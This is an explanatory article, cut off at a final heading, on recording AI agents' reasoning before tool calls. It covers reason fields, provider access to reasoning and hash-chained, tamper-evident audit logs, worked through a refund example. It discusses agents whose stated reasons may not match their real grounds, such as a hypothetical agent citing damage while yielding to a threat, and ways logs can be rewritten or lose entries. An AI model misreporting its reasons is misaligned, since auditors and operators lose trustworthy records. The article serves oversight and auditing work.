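# Recording an AI agent's reasoning before it calls a tool: what it adds to accountability and what it costs

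## What is a reasoning log, and what question does it answer?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, which software outside the model executes. Some tool calls only fetch information, while others are consequential actions, which change stored data or have an effect outside the system, such as deleting a file or paying out money. Many developers have the agent write a few sentences about a call before making it. This text is pre-action reasoning, and a reasoning log is the stored text, with each piece linked to the tool call it precedes. The log is meant to let someone explain later why the agent acted as it did.

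### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the closing message.

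Bolin also shows the data that one such step produces. A user has asked for an architecture diagram in a project's readme file. The model's output begins with a reasoning entry, which holds a short readable summary and an encrypted text. The tool call follows, with the tool's name, the command that prints the file, and an identifier. The software then adds the command's output under the same identifier. All of this goes into the next prompt, so the reasoning is also an input to the model's next step. The shared identifier links the output to the call, but the reasoning entry in Bolin's example lacks that identifier and is connected to the call only by coming before it. A reasoning log therefore has to preserve that order or add a link.

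### Three records of one run

An agent's run can leave three records, which differ mainly in who writes them. The software around the model writes the action log, which contains the tool calls, their arguments and their results. The model writes the text of the reasoning log before each call, and the software only stores it. The model also writes the self-report, an account of what it did, when the work is done. In Codex, the self-report is the closing message to the user.

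Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, make the same distinction for coding agents. They class an agent's stated plan and its final report as narration, and contrast both with the log of executed calls, which the agent does not write. A stated plan may cover many steps, while an entry in a reasoning log concerns one call, but both have the weakness that the same model produces the behaviour and the account of it.

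A log's accuracy can depend on who writes it. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had gone to Ashburn. If the agent had also written the action log, the log would have listed Montreal. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, therefore record tool calls with separate software that the agent cannot alter.

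### A refund outside the window

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer its customer-service mail. The agent's instructions allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, with an exception only for goods that arrived damaged. On 14 May a customer asks for a refund on a lamp, and the agent makes three tool calls.

| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Look up order 7731 | Lamp, $84, delivered 3 April |
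| 10:02:14 | Read the customer's file | Damage report of 5 April, with a photograph |
| 10:02:19 | Refund order 7731, $84 | Refund completed |

The agent then tells the customer she will have the full amount within five days. That message is its self-report. Before the refund call, it had written: "The lamp was delivered 41 days ago, which is outside the 30-day window. The file has a damage report from two days after delivery, with a photo, which fits the exception for damaged goods. Store credit would be poor compensation for a lamp that arrived broken, so I will refund in full."

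From the action log alone, an investigator can tell that the agent opened the customer's file and, five seconds later, at 10:02 on 14 May, issued an $84 refund eleven days past the limit. The log does not show why the agent made the exception. The damage report may have persuaded it. It may have miscounted the days and not noticed that it was making an exception. Or it may have opened the file out of routine and given way to a customer who threatened a bad review. The action log would contain the same three lines in each case. It also has no record of store credit, because an option that the agent rejects generates no call.

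Vispute and Kadam make the same point with an example from database operations. Two runs of an agent investigate a failed connection, and both check the listener, the process that accepts incoming connections. One run does so because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, the other because it has spotted "TNS" in the error message. The calls and results at that step are identical. Vispute and Kadam conclude that a system should record the agent's intent at the time, in fixed fields. They grant that a model's ordinary output often contains a rationale that could be extracted later, but they consider such text too irregular to compare across many runs and warn that it may be a rationalisation. They admit that the fields in their own system are open to the same suspicion, but defend them by analogy with medical case notes and judicial opinions, which are also the writer's own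 account and which audits in those professions still rely on.

The gap also appears in test runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), on the failures of tool-using agents, prints part of a run in which an agent assessed a request to backdate a subscription refund. The agent searched for proof of cancellation and found none, and another call showed that the preconditions for a refund were incomplete. It issued no refund, but it closed the case as "BLOCK" where the evaluators' answer was "DEFER". The agent had made both reads the task required, but the printed calls don't show why it chose that label.

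Recording only the decision does little to help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a label like "selected tool A" omits the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence the agent had at the time. Asking a model for its reasons later cannot recover this information. The same work treats that as inventing a rationale, which is different from re-examining a decision against its recorded inputs. *JARVIS* (2026), which presents an agent that designs and tests circuit boards, describes a fuller record. The agent writes its goal, plan and expected result before any action whose outcome is uncertain, and it records larger design choices along with the options it rejected.

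In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging approaches keep inputs, outputs and context, but fewer keep reasoning. They treated reasoning as a separate item, present only where a log contains explicit plans or rationales. They attribute the difference to effort, since software can often capture an operation by observing it, whereas someone has to arrange for a reason to be recorded and attached to the right action.

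Published templates for audit records can easily leave out the agent's reason for acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample record for agents that delegate work to each other. It has fields for the time, both agents' identities, the skill, the permissions, the outcome and the duration, but none for a reason. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) says an audit trail must preserve why the agent decided to act, but the accompanying sample code records only the time, the session, the function's name, the phase and any error.

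### What accountability requires

Whether a missing reason matters depends on the definition of accountability. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), accountability requires a clear causal chain from human delegation through the agent's planning and decisions to the action. By that definition, an action log without reasons is incomplete.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define accountability more narrowly and exactly, as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

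They derive five dimensions of auditability from the form of an audit verdict, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding (compliance or violation), r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record from tampering. Each dimension secures one element of the verdict, and a verdict missing any element is incomplete or untrustworthy.

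Nian and colleagues don't include a stated reason as a separate element of this scheme. In their formal model, a step has a type, an input, an output, a timestamp and a context, which covers such things as approval state and caller chain. They consider interpretability as a sixth dimension but leave it out because they think it is largely covered by record fidelity, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that survive in the log. This seems too quick, because they define those fields by the action's externally meaningful effect, and the lamp refund has the same effect whatever the agent's reason for it. A stated reason can still serve some of the five dimensions, though some much more than others.

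| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence in the refund case | What a stated reason can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The refund call, its arguments and its result | Nothing; the software records this |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The two reads before the refund; any approval, retry or blocked attempt | A little: it can mention an option that left no step |
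| Policy checkability | Can one decide whether the action complied? | The delivery date, the damage report and the rule | Most, where the rule turns on the ground for the exception |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the refund service back to the agent and whoever instructed it | A pointer to the instruction or document that the agent cites |
| Evidence integrity | Can one trust the evidence? | Protection of the record, for instance by digital signatures | Nothing; the stored reason needs the same protection |

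In Nian and colleagues' framework, a policy check has three possible outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. The outcome is undecidable if the policy requires a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, however many events the log contains. The retailer could check a rule such as "No refund after 30 days unless the customer's file holds a damage report" from the action log, which has the date and the contents of the file. A rule such as "An agent may make an exception only on the ground of damage" also requires the agent's ground for the exception, which nobody can fill in without a reasoning log.

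The retailer could write only rules about what must be on file, and for many purposes that is better because it can check compliance without relying on the agent's word. But such rules do not show whether the agent would have paid without the damage report. This matters because an agent that miscounted the days will probably pay out on the next late order too, damaged or not. A reliable date calculation would fix that, while an agent that gave in to a threat needs different instructions.

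When an agent records its reason, an auditor can decide whether it followed the rule, but that decision may be wrong. If the agent wrote "damage" but paid because of the threat, the auditor will find compliance where there was none. Reasoning in free prose is also harder to check, because someone or something has to interpret it first, and Nian and colleagues limit their framework to policies that a machine can check from structured fields. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a fixed schema for recording an agent's reasoning, acknowledges that its scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the objective quality of the reasoning.

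### Origin in ReAct

Reasoning before acting became common because developers wanted agents to perform better. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model interleave "thoughts" with its actions. Formally, they enlarged the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought from L does not affect the environment or return an observation. It is added to the context, and it can influence the agent's actions only in that way.

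The comparison with acting alone is now dated, because it used PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model that learned the format from a handful of examples in its prompt. For the baseline, Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the same kind of examples. Adding thoughts raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on FEVER, a fact-checking test. Gains were larger on longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best of six prompts succeeded in 45% of games without thoughts and 71% with them. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 30.1% to 40.0%.

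*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenged the interpretation of these gains. It examined tasks such as ALFWorld and attributed performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. That result, too, concerns models from before 2025.

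Yao and colleagues list explanation among the added benefits, noting that people can inspect the thoughts "to understand the decision basis of model actions". They also report that a person can redirect the agent by editing a thought, which is some sign that the text influences what follows. But they scored their agents on finishing tasks, and in the longer tasks they let the model decide when to produce a thought, so many actions had none of their own. An investigator cannot accept that if the refund is one of those actions.

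Anyone who uses such text for accountability makes two claims that ReAct's success rates do not support. The first is that the text explains the action, so that the agent refunded the lamp because of the damage report and would have refused without it. The second is that the explanation is useful enough to justify making the agent generate the text before it acts, and having someone store it and occasionally read it.

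## How is an agent made to state its reasoning before a tool call?

Developers can make an agent state its reasoning before a tool call in several ways, and their choice limits what an investigator can later conclude from the log. Under most methods the model can leave the reasoning out, and under one of the most convenient it names the tool before it gives a reason.

### A prompted thought

The oldest method is the ReAct thought, which works with any model that follows instructions. The retailer in the refund example could add one line to the agent's instructions: "Before each tool call, explain in two or three sentences why you are making it." The model would then write its sentences about the damage report as ordinary text and make the refund call in the same response.

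Claude, Anthropic's family of models, returns a response as a list of typed blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a note that the model writes before a tool call comes back as a text block, or as a "thinking" block on some newer models. Software can store that block with the call that follows it. But the model is not guaranteed to write a note before every call, or to include a reason in the note rather than just "Let me take care of that for you."

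The wording of the instruction matters too. Anthropic warns in *Thinking*, its current documentation of Claude's reasoning, that several recent models may refuse a request for their internal reasoning in the response text. It directs developers to the thinking blocks instead. A short justification of the next action is a more modest request, but a developer would be wise to test the prompt first.

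### Native reasoning between calls

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers or acts. It produces this native reasoning without special instruction. Claude returns the reasoning in thinking blocks before the text or tool call, though developers can read at best a summary of it.

The usefulness of a reasoning log depends heavily on whether the model reasons once per turn or again after each tool result, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. In Anthropic's example, a user asks how much revenue 150 units at $50 each would bring in, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. Without interleaving, the model reasons once, calls a calculator, and then queries the company's database with no further reasoning. With interleaving, it reasons again after the calculator's result, before making the query. In the refund example, an agent without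 interleaving would do all its reasoning before it looked up the order. It would not yet know the delivery date or have seen the damage report, so the log could not include the reason for the exception.

Claude models with adaptive thinking automatically interleave reasoning with tool calls. In this mode, the model decides when and how deeply to reason, so it may skip reasoning on requests it finds simple. Forcing the model to call a tool doesn't make it reason first. Anthropic notes that on Claude models that accept this setting, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models reject the setting.

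Only position links the reasoning to the call, as in Bolin's Codex example. If one thinking block precedes two calls, a logging program has to attach it to both, even if the reasoning concerns only one.

### A tool for thinking

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) proposed giving the model a tool whose only purpose is to hold a thought. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reprinted a definition in which the tool takes a single text argument, "thought", and is described to the model as fetching no information and changing no data. As Willison remarks, the tool does nothing. The text stays in the context, like a ReAct thought.

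Because the thought is itself a tool call, an existing action log will capture it with a time and an identifier. The developer gets the model's own words rather than a summary. But the thought has a different identifier from the refund that follows it, and the model can issue the refund without recording a thought first.

Anthropic wanted the tool to improve performance. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with detailed policies. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.370 to 0.570 in the airline tasks and from 0.783 to 0.812 in the retail tasks. The airline result came from combining the tool with a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about such requests. Without that prompt, the tool did about as well as the model's native reasoning, better than the baseline but well below 0.570. On SWE-bench, a test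 of software repair, the tool added 1.6% on average, based on 30 samples with it and 144 without. Anthropic found no improvement on tasks that needed only one tool call or several parallel calls, or on simple instructions.

Built-in reasoning has since largely replaced the tool. In December 2025 Anthropic updated its post to recommend its built-in feature, "extended thinking", in most cases, saying it offers similar benefits with better integration and performance. The tool may still be useful with models that cannot reason between calls, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

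### Messages to the user

Some agents also tell the user what they are about to do. OpenAI calls these messages tool preambles and states in its *GPT-5 prompting guide* that it trained GPT-5 to write them. Developers can prompt the model to write anything from one short plan at the start to a detailed explanation of every call. OpenAI's "phase" field labels a message as commentary or as the final answer, so software can separate the two when it stores them. A developer who wants to keep the commentary should store it as it arrives. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model to make its final answer self-contained, because the user's view collapses the earlier updates once that answer appears.

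Recent Claude models have a similar feature, which Anthropic calls progress updates. Each update describes what the model has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the model has found that some code never renews an expired login token and is about to edit the file. The update comes immediately before the call it introduces, and each call has at most one, so an update is tied more closely to a specific call than most free text is.

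But the model can skip any update, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long chains of calls, which are often the runs an investigator most needs explained. Anthropic also describes the updates as notes for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning. The refund agent might tell the customer that it is refunding her because the lamp arrived broken, but it would have little reason to mention that it had considered store credit or that her threat of a bad review had influenced its decision.

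### A reason field in the tool's definition

The methods so far leave the tool's definition alone. A developer can also extend the definition with a reason field, an extra argument in which the model writes its reasoning. The software removes the field before the tool runs. For the lamp, the model's call might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_03",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "arguments": {
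    "reason": "41 days since delivery, so outside the window. Damage report with photo on file, which fits the exception.",
    "order": 7731,
    "amount_usd": 84
  }
}
```

The logging software stores the whole object, including the reason, but the refund service receives only the order number and the amount. The reason and the action share one identifier, so nobody has to work out which reason belongs to which action from their positions in the output.

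Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, give this idea its fullest treatment. They add an argument named "think" to a function f and require that it leave the result unchanged:

f′(args, think) = f(args)

They then describe how the model produces the call. With x as the user's request and C as the context, such as the function descriptions and the conversation so far, they write:

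P(think, args | x, C) = P(think | x, C) · P(args | x, C, think)

The equation describes a model that first produces a reason and then produces arguments that depend on it. Wei and colleagues claim that this ensures that the reasoning comes first and informs the arguments, but the equation can't ensure that. It is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two quantities in either order, so one could equally write the same joint probability as P(args | x, C) · P(think | x, C, args). Wei and colleagues also give no rule for where the field goes, and they register it as optional, so the model can leave it out.

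They go a step further for functions with many interdependent arguments. A database query, for instance, may need one justification for the table and another for the filter. They therefore replace a complex argument with a pair, a reason and a value, and the software strips out the reasons before it runs the function. A score between 0 and 1 determines which arguments get this treatment:

ψ(p) = σ(α₁ · dep(p) + α₂ · type(p) + α₃ · constraint(p))

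Here dep measures how much the argument depends on others, type how complex its data type is, and constraint how strict its validation rules are. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the α's are weights. An argument that scores above 0.6 gets its own reason. If σ is the usual logistic function and the weights are positive, the score cannot fall below 0.5, and a score of 0.6 requires a weighted sum of about 0.41. Wei and colleagues don't report the weights, so readers cannot work out which arguments would score above 0.6.

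The score is also poorly suited to accountability, because it rises with the difficulty of filling in an argument, regardless of the consequences of the call. A tool that deletes a customer's account may need only an account number, a very simple argument, but an auditor would want a reason for that call more than for an intricate search query.

Wei and colleagues also tune the field's description, which the model reads. A second model rewrites it over several rounds, using past calls and their correct arguments. A separate procedure revises the tool's description so that the model's reasons come closer to those written by human annotators. This may well improve the call's arguments, but matching human-written reasons is a doubtful aim for a log, because it favours reasons that people expect to read, whether or not those reasons influenced the call.

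They tested the method on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real programming interfaces, with seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average share of tasks completed within ten tool calls rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o went from 57.5% to 59.2%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 31.2%. These gains are larger than the variation between the three runs. The baseline agents already wrote ReAct thoughts, so the gains are an estimate of what reasoning inside the call adds to reasoning before it.

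The evidence on the quality of the arguments is weaker. GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, compared the arguments from both versions and chose those written with the extra reasoning in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. It chose the standard version in about 18% of cases overall, typically for simple functions with one argument. Wei and colleagues do not report token use. They mention scores for the coherence of the reasoning but do not give them, so the study provides little evidence about the text that a log would keep. None of the seven was a reasoning model, and a current model that has already reasoned at length before the call may gain less.

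Developers can use the method without building it themselves. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) presents the Tool Argument Augmenter in Spring AI, a framework for Java applications. The developer lists the extra fields once, and the augmenter adds them to the tool definitions before these reach the model. It then extracts the model's entries from each call and passes them to a function the developer chooses, such as one that writes to a log. It can also remove the entries so that the tool receives only its usual arguments. Developers don't have to change any of the tools, including outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools and data.

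In Tzolov's example, a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam, and the model supplies the city for a weather tool, along with its reasoning, a confidence level and some notes to remember. The tool receives only the city. Other samples have fields for the alternatives the model considered and the result it expects. The expected result is especially useful because a reviewer can compare it with what the tool returned, and few stated reasons can be checked that way.

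Even with this method, the developer has to make sure each reason is linked to its call. Tzolov's sample code logs the tool's name, the thought and the confidence level, but not the call's identifier. If an agent issued two refunds in one run, a reader of that log would have to match the reasons to the refunds by time. Tzolov also warns that too many extra fields increase token use and can confuse the model.

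### A labelled line

A developer who can't change the tool definitions can ask the model for a line with a fixed label, such as "DECISION: refund in full, damage report of 5 April". Software then finds the label and stores the text after it. This works with any model that follows instructions, and the entries are more uniform than free-form reasoning. But the model can omit or misspell the label. The line is also outside the tool call, so only its position links it to the call unless both contain the same identifier.

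Training can make a fixed format more dependable. In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 270 million parameters, on 12,000 examples in which a tagged passage of reasoning precedes each tool call. In 240 test cases, the model always wrote the passage and named the right function 99.2% of the time. Training alone can't be credited for the model always writing the passage, because Nacar and colleagues also enforced it when they ran the model. They also report that strict format checkers marked many of the outputs as failures because the checkers required the call to come first. Anyone who adds reasoning to an existing agent may therefore have to change the software that reads its output.

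### Why the position of the reason matters

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. Nacar and colleagues' training formula writes this probability in the standard form, P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the prompt and y₍<t₎ is the earlier tokens. A reason generated after a tool call's arguments therefore cannot have shaped them.

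In Tzolov's example, the city comes first, in both the definition and the model's response, and the thought follows. The order matters little when the argument is "Amsterdam". In the refund call, however, if the model writes the amount first, the $84 is fixed before it writes anything about the damage report. Its explanation may still be correct, since the report may have influenced the amount directly, but the amount would have been the same without the explanation. A reason written first could have affected the amount, though the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

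Developers can put the reason field at the top of the tool's definition, but they should check whether the model's raw output keeps that order. They should also store the raw output, because JSON, the format of these calls, attaches no meaning to the order of fields, and some databases rearrange them. An auditor who sees only the rearranged version can't tell whether the model wrote the reason before the other fields.

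Even when the reason field comes first, the model fills it in after choosing the tool. In the streamed output that Anthropic documents, a tool call opens with the tool's name and an empty set of arguments, which the model then fills in. Tzolov's sample field is meant to hold the model's reason for calling the tool, but by then the reason can no longer influence that choice. If the retailer has separate tools for refunds and store credit, a reason field can't help the agent decide between them. The retailer could instead use a single tool for settling complaints, with the arguments in the order reason, remedy, amount, or have the model write its reason before the call begins.

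A reasoning model produces its native reasoning before any part of the call, so the agent may have decided on the refund there and then restated its grounds in the reason field. The log may hold two accounts of one decision, and the later one is more convenient to store.

### Reasons rewritten to fit the action

A reason can also enter the log after the action is fixed. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied how a few hostile agents can sway a group. Their agents, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, reviewed security alerts and chose to escalate or dismiss each one. The agents used no tools, but how the experiment handled their reasons is useful for designing logs.

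The prompt told the model to write two labelled lines, ANSWER and then REASON. The software took the probabilities that the model gave the two options at the answer, rescaled them, and used them to draw the action at random, rather than carrying out the written answer. If the model put the probability of dismissal at 45%, it might write "escalate" and a reason for escalating, while the draw produced a dismissal. Magistrali and Shani had a good reason for this design, since they wanted an explicit probability for every decision, but it meant that the stated reason could be for an action the software didn't take.

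In the experiment's runs where agents could read each other's reasons, the stated reason contradicted the action in 27.2% of the 92,874 recorded decisions by non-hostile agents. The software discarded those reasons. It had the model write a new reason to match the action for 11.0% of all decisions and left the reason blank for 16.2%. Magistrali and Shani call the new reasons post hoc justifications, and add that no generated rationale is evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

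If such a procedure produced a reasoning log, about one in eight of the log's reasons would be of this kind, and they would look like all the others. The log would also lose the contradictions, the entries an auditor would most like to see. If the refund agent had written "no exception applies, refuse" and the system had paid out anyway, a regenerated entry citing the damage report would make the malfunction look like a sound decision. A blank entry would be more useful because it would at least show that something is missing.

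Most tool-calling agents write the reason and the call in one pass, so they avoid this problem. A related one can arise when software rejects a malformed call and prompts the model to retry, or when a human reviewer changes an argument before approving the call. The stored reason may then belong to a call that never ran. Developers can keep the record clear by storing the original reason with the original call and giving any later text its own timestamp and a label marking it as later.

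### The methods compared

The reason field links the text most firmly to the call, but only the methods that place the text before the call can affect which tool the agent chooses. A developer can combine them, but the agent then writes more text.

| Method | Availability | Structure | Link to the call | Can it affect the choice of tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted thought | Any model that follows instructions; the model may skip it | Free text | Position in the output | Yes |
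| Native reasoning | Reasoning models; may be absent before simple calls | Free text, which the provider may shorten or withhold | Position in the output | Yes |
| "Think" tool | Any model that can call tools; the model decides when to use it | Text argument of a separate call | Order of the calls; the thought has its own identifier | Yes |
| Message to the user | Some recent models; Claude writes fewer in long chains of calls | Short text, in some systems with a label | Position; directly before the call in Claude's case | Yes |
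| Reason field | Any model that can call tools, if the developer can extend the definitions | One or more named fields | Same identifier as the call | No, only the arguments written after it |
| Labelled line | Any model that follows instructions; the model may omit the label | Fixed label, then free text | Position, unless the line repeats an identifier | Yes, if it comes before the call |

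## Can the operator see, keep and vouch for the reasoning?

The operator, the company that runs the agent, receives everything the model writes in its visible output, including the text of a reason field. But the leading commercial providers generate native reasoning on their own machines and may send back only a summary, an encrypted block or an empty field.

### What the providers return

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main providers using documentation saved on 22 May 2026. In this comparison, Anthropic returns the raw reasoning to callers who ask for it, OpenAI returns only summaries, and Google shows the full text in its web console but sends programs only a signed token.

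The entry for Anthropic is wrong, at least for current models. Anthropic tells developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". A thinking block contains either a summary or an empty field, depending on the "display" setting, and many models default to the empty field. Ansari lists a third display mode, "enabled", that returns the raw text, but in Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, "enabled" belongs to a different setting, which turns reasoning on. The entry would have been right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, that model returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries.

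A retailer that never changes the default could log months of empty fields and notice only when someone needs an explanation.

Anthropic sends the full reasoning in encrypted form. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, explains that the encrypted text sits in a signature field. When the operator passes a thinking block back, the API uses this field to verify that Claude generated the block. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now also returns an error if the instructions, tool definitions or messages before a thinking block have changed. Anthropic can therefore detect some kinds of tampering, but only when an operator continues a conversation. An outside auditor still cannot read the encrypted text. Ansari classes such signatures as authenticated by the provider, which is weaker assurance than a record whose origin a third party could verify.

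OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* supports Ansari's entry for the company and confirms that users get only summaries of reasoning tokens, for safety reasons. OpenAI also offers encrypted reasoning to developers who cannot let it store the conversation.

Even the summary can be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shared a response that o3, a reasoning model, generated in July 2025. The summary directly before a tool call is empty, and so is the encrypted field. We can't tell from one user's complaint about an old model how often this happens, but a logging program should at least flag such gaps.

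Ansari reports that Google's Gemini 3 models attach a signature to tool calls as well as to reasoning, and that Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. Given the mistake about Anthropic, an operator should check these claims before relying on them, especially whether the API can also return a summary.

| Model | What the operator's software receives | Who can read the full reasoning |
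|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | A summary or an empty field, plus the full text in encrypted form | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's commercial reasoning models | A summary, which may be empty; encrypted text on request | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 (Google), according to Ansari | A signed token | Google, and users of its web console |
| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss | The full text | Whoever runs the model |

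### What a summary loses

Suppose the refund agent wrote 400 words of native reasoning, in which it counted the days, considered store credit, twice mentioned the customer's threat of a bad review, and settled on the exception for damaged goods. A fair summary might read, "Checked the delivery date and the damage report; the exception applies." An investigator who reads only this summary cannot tell whether the agent never mentioned the threat or the summary left it out. If a complete transcript didn't mention the threat, the investigator would at least know that the agent had not written about it.

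The summary also played no part in producing the refund. The model worked from its full reasoning, and the summary is produced only for the reader. Yao and colleagues could edit a ReAct thought and see the agent act differently, but an operator cannot run that test on a summary.

A reason field isn't shortened the way a summary is, but it may only restate a decision the agent already made in its native reasoning. If the provider also returns a summary of that reasoning, the retailer should keep both the field and the summary, because a mismatch between them is worth investigating.

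Operators of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can see and keep the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how the company's open-weight models, released in 2025, can return the raw reasoning and a summary in separate fields. An application can then show the summary to a customer while the operator stores the original. An operator that has the weights can also edit the reasoning and run the step again.

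That operator has a harder time convincing anyone else that the log is genuine. If the retailer runs gpt-oss on its own servers, it generates and stores the text and could rewrite it, and no provider's signature would expose the change. The retailer can read everything but has to supply the authentication itself, whereas with Claude it holds an authenticated block that it can't read.

### Storing the reason before the call runs

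To vouch for a log, the operator must be able to show that each reason is what the agent wrote at the time. The software should store the reason and the requested call before it lets the call run. If it stores them afterwards, a crash can leave a completed refund with no recorded reason, and a reason written later could pass for the original. The software should also add the call's identifier to any reason that lacks one.

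A separate program should write the log where the agent cannot alter it, as Vispute and Kadam's software does for tool calls. The log also has to survive whatever happens to the agent's environment. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the developer Brian Kuan cites a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days, and by Kuan's account of the company's write-up, only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

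Nian and colleagues rank the protection of stored records on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, as in an ordinary database table. Level 1 is append-only storage, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash links each entry to the one before it, and at level 3, entries also carry digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

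Aegis, their example of level 3, is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and can block it or hold it for a human. It stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. It has no separate place for a reason, but it would store a reason field along with the other arguments. The retailer's software would have to remove that field only after Aegis has intercepted the call, or the signed record would lack the reason.

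### A chain of three records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same one. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint is computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of record i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ∥ means that the two pieces are joined end to end. For the lamp, the chain might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

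| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:18, call_03, reason: "41 days since delivery … fits the exception" | 0000 | 7a3f |
| 2 | 10:02:19, call_03, request: refund order 7731, $84 | 7a3f | c29e |
| 3 | 10:02:19, call_03, result: refund completed | c29e | 51b8 |

Suppose an employee later changes the reason to "goodwill gesture". An auditor who recomputes the first fingerprint gets e604, which does not match the stored 7a3f. If the employee replaces 7a3f with e604, the second fingerprint no longer matches, because it was computed from 7a3f. The employee can then recompute every later fingerprint, which changes the last one from 51b8 to, say, 0d77. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of 51b8 can prove the change.

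Digital signatures make this harder for the employee, who would also need the signing key, but they don't stop the retailer, which owns the key. Help Net Security explains that detecting changes by the retailer requires a witness outside its control, who regularly stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Kuan, who wrote the halo-record logging package, has a financial interest in this argument because he plans to fund his work by selling such a service, but the argument is correct. If the witness collects the record count and fingerprint at midnight, the retailer can rewrite the afternoon's records until then.

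The count is needed to detect records deleted from the end of a chain. If someone deletes the second of three records, the third no longer fits, but if they delete the third, the first two still pass every check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) confirmed this in a short test of a signed log. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or argument fingerprint. It missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

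A chain also cannot reveal that a record is missing if nobody wrote it. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents, describes a test for such gaps but has no results yet. The test would crash the logging components on purpose, then compare the log with the calls that the receiving services observed. Any call without a record would count as a defect. The retailer could similarly compare its log with the refund service's own list of payments.

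Reasons are harder to check in this way because no outside service receives them. The retailer's best option is to require every record of a consequential call to link to a record of its reason, and to flag or stop calls whose reason record is missing or blank.

None of these measures bears on whether the reason is true. A chain preserves a false reason just as well as a true one.

### How much time this adds

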